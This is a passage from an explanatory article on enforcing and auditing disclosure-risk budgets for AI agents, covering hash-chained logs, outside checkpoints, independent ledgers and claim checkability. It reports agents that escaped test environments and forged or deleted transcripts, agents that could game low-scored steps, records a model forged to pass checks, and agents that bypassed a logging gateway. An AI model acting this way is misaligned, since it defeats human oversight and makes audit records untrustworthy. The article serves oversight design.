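The largest improvement was in coding with a limit of 50, where the agent solved 50% more tasks with almost the same number of calls. With the count, agents made fewer calls under the tight limit in customer service, but slightly more in most of the other tests. In web research, agents without the count tended to stop early when the limit was generous. Raising their limit from 30 calls per tool to 100 increased the average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2.

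Some of the improvement may come from the tracker's advice rather than its count. The tracker includes guidelines for different budget levels, and each note includes the instruction to "make the best use of the available resources." That instruction is sensible for searches but risky for disclosures, because the hospital doesn't want its agent to look for ways to use up the points. A version for risk budgets should show the count without encouraging the agent to use the budget.

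Showing an agent its total could also help it evade the rule. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could learn to choose steps that each score low but together achieve something forbidden. Under a points limit, the agent is allowed to stop just below 10, so the danger comes from answers that are assigned too few points. An agent that knows its total could choose more of those answers.

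The agent's copy of the count can still become outdated or disappear during compaction. If the monitor bases its decisions only on its own counter, these errors may make the agent waste points or refuse permitted questions, but they can't push the group's recorded total above 10.

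## What can logs prove about the total?

A monitor can keep a research group's recorded total at or below 10 points, but the hospital's data-protection office may later have to establish that the true total also stayed within that limit, usually with only a log as evidence. Standard methods can reveal later changes to the log (integrity), but no check of the log alone can establish that nothing is missing from it (completeness).

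Agents may try to change the evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal security evaluations. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that agents had tried to forge, edit or delete transcripts of their actions.

### Chaining the entries together

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always has the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The table shows a log of three answers, with invented four-character fingerprints. Real ones are typically 64 characters long.

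| Entry | Points | Previous entry's fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | none | 7c1f |
| 2 | 2 | 7c1f | b204 |
| 3 | 3 | b204 | 5e9a |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 from 2 points to 1. Its fingerprint becomes, say, 93d7, but entry 3 still contains the old one, b204, so the chain breaks. Deleting entry 2 or swapping two entries also breaks it. But no later entry contains entry 3's fingerprint, so someone could change or delete entry 3 unnoticed. Anyone who controls the whole log could also change entry 2 and recompute everything after it. Kodathala (2026) points out in *aiAuthZ* that only a copy of the latest fingerprint stored elsewhere can reveal this.

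Such a copy is an outside checkpoint. A regulator who already holds 5e9a can detect a rewritten log because it will end in a different fingerprint. A checkpoint can also expose a fork, where an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. A checkpoint doesn't protect entries added after it.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and deletion at the final entry. Their system also groups entries into batches of 100 and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, combining the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. Checking the entries against the sealed batches also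 exposed the changes to the final entry, but only outside checkpoints exposed forks.

### An answer that nobody recorded

The three entries in the table add up to 8 points. Suppose the agent also gave the group a 4-point answer that never reached the log. The true total is then 12, not the recorded 8. Every fingerprint and the outside checkpoint still match, and any digital signatures on the entries still verify, because nobody has altered an entry. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the omission if the recorder numbers only what it receives.

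Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to the record that aider's harness keeps, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it was bound to, because the harness computed the fingerprints from the false records. The test therefore illustrates a limit of hash chains but doesn't measure how often real records are false.

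Their results for unmodified software are better evidence of a practical problem. SWE-agent, another coding agent, left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. When the model requested several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The harness didn't run the rejected calls, so in the hospital they would have added no points. An auditor with only the record couldn't know that calls were missing or that they hadn't run.

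Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with the altered and original versions. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Majority votes of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

Dai and colleagues therefore kept a separate ledger that the harness could not change. It contained the messages between the harness and the model, the programs started and the files changed. They checked the harness's record against the ledger for missing entries and for entries the ledger did not contain. This exposed all 28 of aider's false records. In a stricter test, they fixed the comparison rules before producing any records, and found 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms in 84 unaltered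 records.

A second record covers only the events that reach it. In one experiment, the harness changed a software test's result from fail to pass before the model or the record received it, so the record's copy of the messages contained the same false result. The record still exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it also held the test program's exit code. In the hospital's case, the model's messages may show that the agent wrote an answer, but not that the researchers received it, so the hospital needs a record from the system that delivers the answers.

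The two records also have to match one to one. Dai and colleagues gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. Repeating a genuine sentence worked in all 35 attempts, until they allowed each ledger entry to match only one entry in the record. A risk total can also be too low if the log omits a duplicate. If a group receives two identical 2-point answers and the log contains only one, a comparison that checks only the text will miss 2 points. Giving every answer its own identifier prevents this.

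### What makes a claim checkable

Before comparing records, an auditor has to know what they are supposed to establish. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a checkable claim must specify four things in advance:

- the rule and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, who writes them, and that the auditor can obtain them
- how the auditor will get from the records to a verdict

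The hospital could replace the vague claim "Our agent respects disclosure limits" with the claim that no group's total exceeded 10 points in March under version 3 of its points rule, counting from each group's balance on 1 March. It would list the records as the agent's log, the delivery system's log and the administrators' log of budget changes, and explain how the office will compare them.

The records contradict a claim that the agent followed the rule if they establish that at least one genuine action broke it. They support the claim if they cover every relevant action and show that each one followed the rule. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

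Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The checkable version of this claim covers emails with attachments sent in March. For each one, the firm's authorisation server must have recorded an approval that names the recipient and the attachment.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The claim is undecidable |
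| The agent's log, the server's approval and the mail gateway's delivery record match for one email | This email followed the rule, but the others still need checking |
| The gateway delivered an email for which the server's complete log has no approval, although someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window | The claim is contradicted |
| The server's log for the relevant hour is lost, and no approval appears elsewhere | This email is undecidable |
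| The agent's signed log verifies and has three emails, but the gateway's has four from the same account | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have sent it |

The example explains the method but doesn't test it, and Zhao reports no trial with real auditors.

Logs can support a claim about the total only if evidence from outside the agent's control could reveal an action the agent left out. Each action's exact details must also be authorised. In the hospital, an approval to restore a group's budget should name the group and the amount, and someone other than the agent should record it. Even then, the office should check who could have produced the approval. In Kodathala's system, the gateway that checks messages holds the same secret key as the user who signs them, so an outsider can't rule out that the gateway signed a message itself.

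The third condition is completeness, which an auditor has to establish separately from integrity. The proof compares two histories. In one, the agent sends emails A and B, both with approval. In the other, it also sends email C without approval and leaves C out of its log. An auditor who has only the log sees the same evidence in both cases, so must reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the auditor can safely answer only "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints can't change this, because they depend only on the recorded entries, which are the same in both histories.

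The proof assumes that the agent and its operators may leave actions out of the log but never record an action that didn't happen. This assumption is reasonable if they want to hide violations, but a faulty harness could log one answer twice and make a permitted total look too high.

### Reaching a verdict on a total

An auditor can sometimes reach a verdict even when entries are missing, because each of the hospital's answers adds between 1 and 4 points. If the genuine entries add up to R points and the delivery system shows m further answers, the true total is between R + m and R + 4m.

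| Points in the log | Missing answers | True total | Verdict on "at most 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 7 to 10 | supported |
| 8 | 1 | 9 to 12 | undecidable |
| 8 | 3 | 11 to 20 | contradicted |
| 8 | unknown | 8 or more | undecidable |
| 11 | unknown | 11 or more | contradicted |

The third row is a violation even though nobody knows what the missing answers were. The last two rows show what the office can conclude without a second record. Missing answers can only raise the total, so genuine entries that add up to more than 10 prove that the group exceeded its limit, but entries that add up to 8 can't prove that it stayed within the limit.

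However, the office can prove that a sum of 11 points is a violation only if it has a complete record of budget changes. The sum may be allowed if an ethics board restored the group's budget halfway through the month. Similarly, the firm's missing approval counts as a violation only if the server's log is complete.

A nearly complete log can still leave a large error in the risk total. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what agents are authorised to do, proposes measuring the share of tool calls seen by the receiving system that also have a log entry. The target is 100%, with any gap treated as a defect. That strict target suits a risk total because a log with 99% of the hospital's answers could still be 4 points short for one group, which is 40% of that group's budget.

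### What each entry needs

Even a complete log may lack the information an auditor needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove that if a rule depends on a field and no relevant entry contains it, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains. To recompute the hospital's totals, the office needs at least these fields:

| Field | Why the office needs it |
|---|---|
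| Cost | To add up the points. It also needs the question and the answer to check that the points are right |
| Rule version | To apply the points rule that was in force at the time |
| Budget owner | To add the points to the right group's total |
| Order of events | To work out the total before each answer |
| Resets | To know when a budget changed, by how much, and who approved it |

The order of events matters most when budgets change. A group that uses 6 points, has its budget restored and then uses another 6 never exceeds its limit, but if the hospital restores the budget only after the second 6, the group's total has already reached 12. The log must also distinguish answers the agent delivered from those it only drafted or refused.

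Brömme explains that an outside checkpoint proves an entry existed by a certain time, but not when the event happened. When several agents submit checkpoints at once, network delays and fees can affect which appears first. Because checkpoints alone don't establish the order of events, Brömme recommends a separate component that gives each event a sequence number.

General-purpose logs may lack some of these fields. The Agent Flight Recorder stores eight kinds of information about each action, including the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what the agent ran and what changed. It records the policy version but has no dedicated field for the risk an action adds or for the budget owner, so the hospital would have to add those fields.

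### What protected logs cost

The measured costs are small, although the tests measured different things.

| System | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | 0.048 ms per event, compared with 0.020 ms for plain logging | 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 |
| aiAuthZ | 0.006 to 0.030 ms per decision | not reported |
| Checks before each action, with protected records (Nian and colleagues) | 8.3 ms per action | not reported |
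| Separate ledger (Dai and colleagues) | not reported | 2.78 times the size of the agent's records |

The figures from The Flight Recorder and from Nian and colleagues are medians. At 512 bytes each, a million events would take about half a gigabyte. The ledger is larger than the records it checks mainly because two of the agents rewrite their whole file at every step, and the ledger keeps every copy. Without those copies, it would be only 1.08 times the size of the records.

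The time added by recording may also differ between machines. *NovaFabric* (2026) cites measurements in which recording agents' activity added a fixed time per machine (4.56 seconds in one setting and 2.19 in another) rather than a percentage of the work.

Bindschaedler and colleagues put their checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. They estimate that checkpointing 100,000 events, once every 100 events, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. A checkpoint every 10 events would raise the low-cost figure to $22.95 but leave fewer recent entries unprotected. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a third party to trust. A hospital that already has a regulator or outside auditor could send the fingerprints to them instead.

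None of these logging methods guarantees a complete log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. In Kodathala's tests with two kinds of agent software, when the software's own file, web and command tools remained switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway had nothing to log. Kodathala recommends the same measures that stop an agent from bypassing a monitor.

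### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring it after it goes on the market and while it is in use. As Zhao points out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A system could therefore meet the logging requirement without recording a risk total.

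The requirement has not yet taken effect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law postponed it on 27 July 2026, days before the original start date of 2 August. According to the Council of the EU, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products. Whether the hospital's agent counts as high-risk would depend on its use.

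Consensus guidance from a 2026 meeting of AI safety experts in Singapore is voluntary but more detailed. Under it, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. Developers should log the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and let users inspect what it did on their behalf. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs and make tampering evident. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep the logs consistent. The practical advice on auditability doesn't include a second record from an independent system, so an organisation could follow it and still be unable to prove that a total is complete.

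Bindschaedler and colleagues disagree with the advice to log reasoning. They leave reasoning out because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and a model's provider may forbid customers to record it. The hospital's total doesn't depend on reasoning, since the points come from the answers the researchers received.

### Keeping patients' data out of the log

A full log can reveal the information the limit is meant to protect. An auditor who read the counts of 41 and 42 would learn the diagnosis that the hospital has to keep from researchers.

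One solution is to put only fingerprints and basic details in the chain and store the encrypted contents separately. The Agent Flight Recorder uses a different key for each entry, so an auditor investigating three answers out of a thousand can receive just three keys. The Merkle tree lets the auditor confirm that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 using about seven other fingerprints, without reading the other 99 entries. But each batch also has a master key, and anyone who obtains it can read the whole batch.

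Fingerprints can leak information too. If an entry contains only a count between 0 and 1,000, someone can compute all 1,001 fingerprints and find the one that matches. Adding a long random number to the entry before computing its fingerprint prevents this, as long as the random number stays secret.

Another way to protect privacy is to record less. Brömme suggests concentrating on high-impact events and not recording low-value ones indiscriminately. This can work for rules about single actions, but if the hospital treated 1-point answers as too minor to log, a group could use its whole budget on them without leaving an entry. Zhao's suggestion that the second record should contain only the fields needed for the verdict suits a total better. To check that no answer is missing, the delivery system could record each answer's identifier, group and time without its contents.

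The hospital may eventually have to delete patients' data. Kodathala's system erases an entry's encrypted contents but keeps the entry, its fingerprint and the decision, so the chain still verifies. If the points also remain, the office can still add them up, but it can no longer check whether they were right. If someone later discovers that two old answers together identify a patient, the office won't be able to tell from the log which groups received both.
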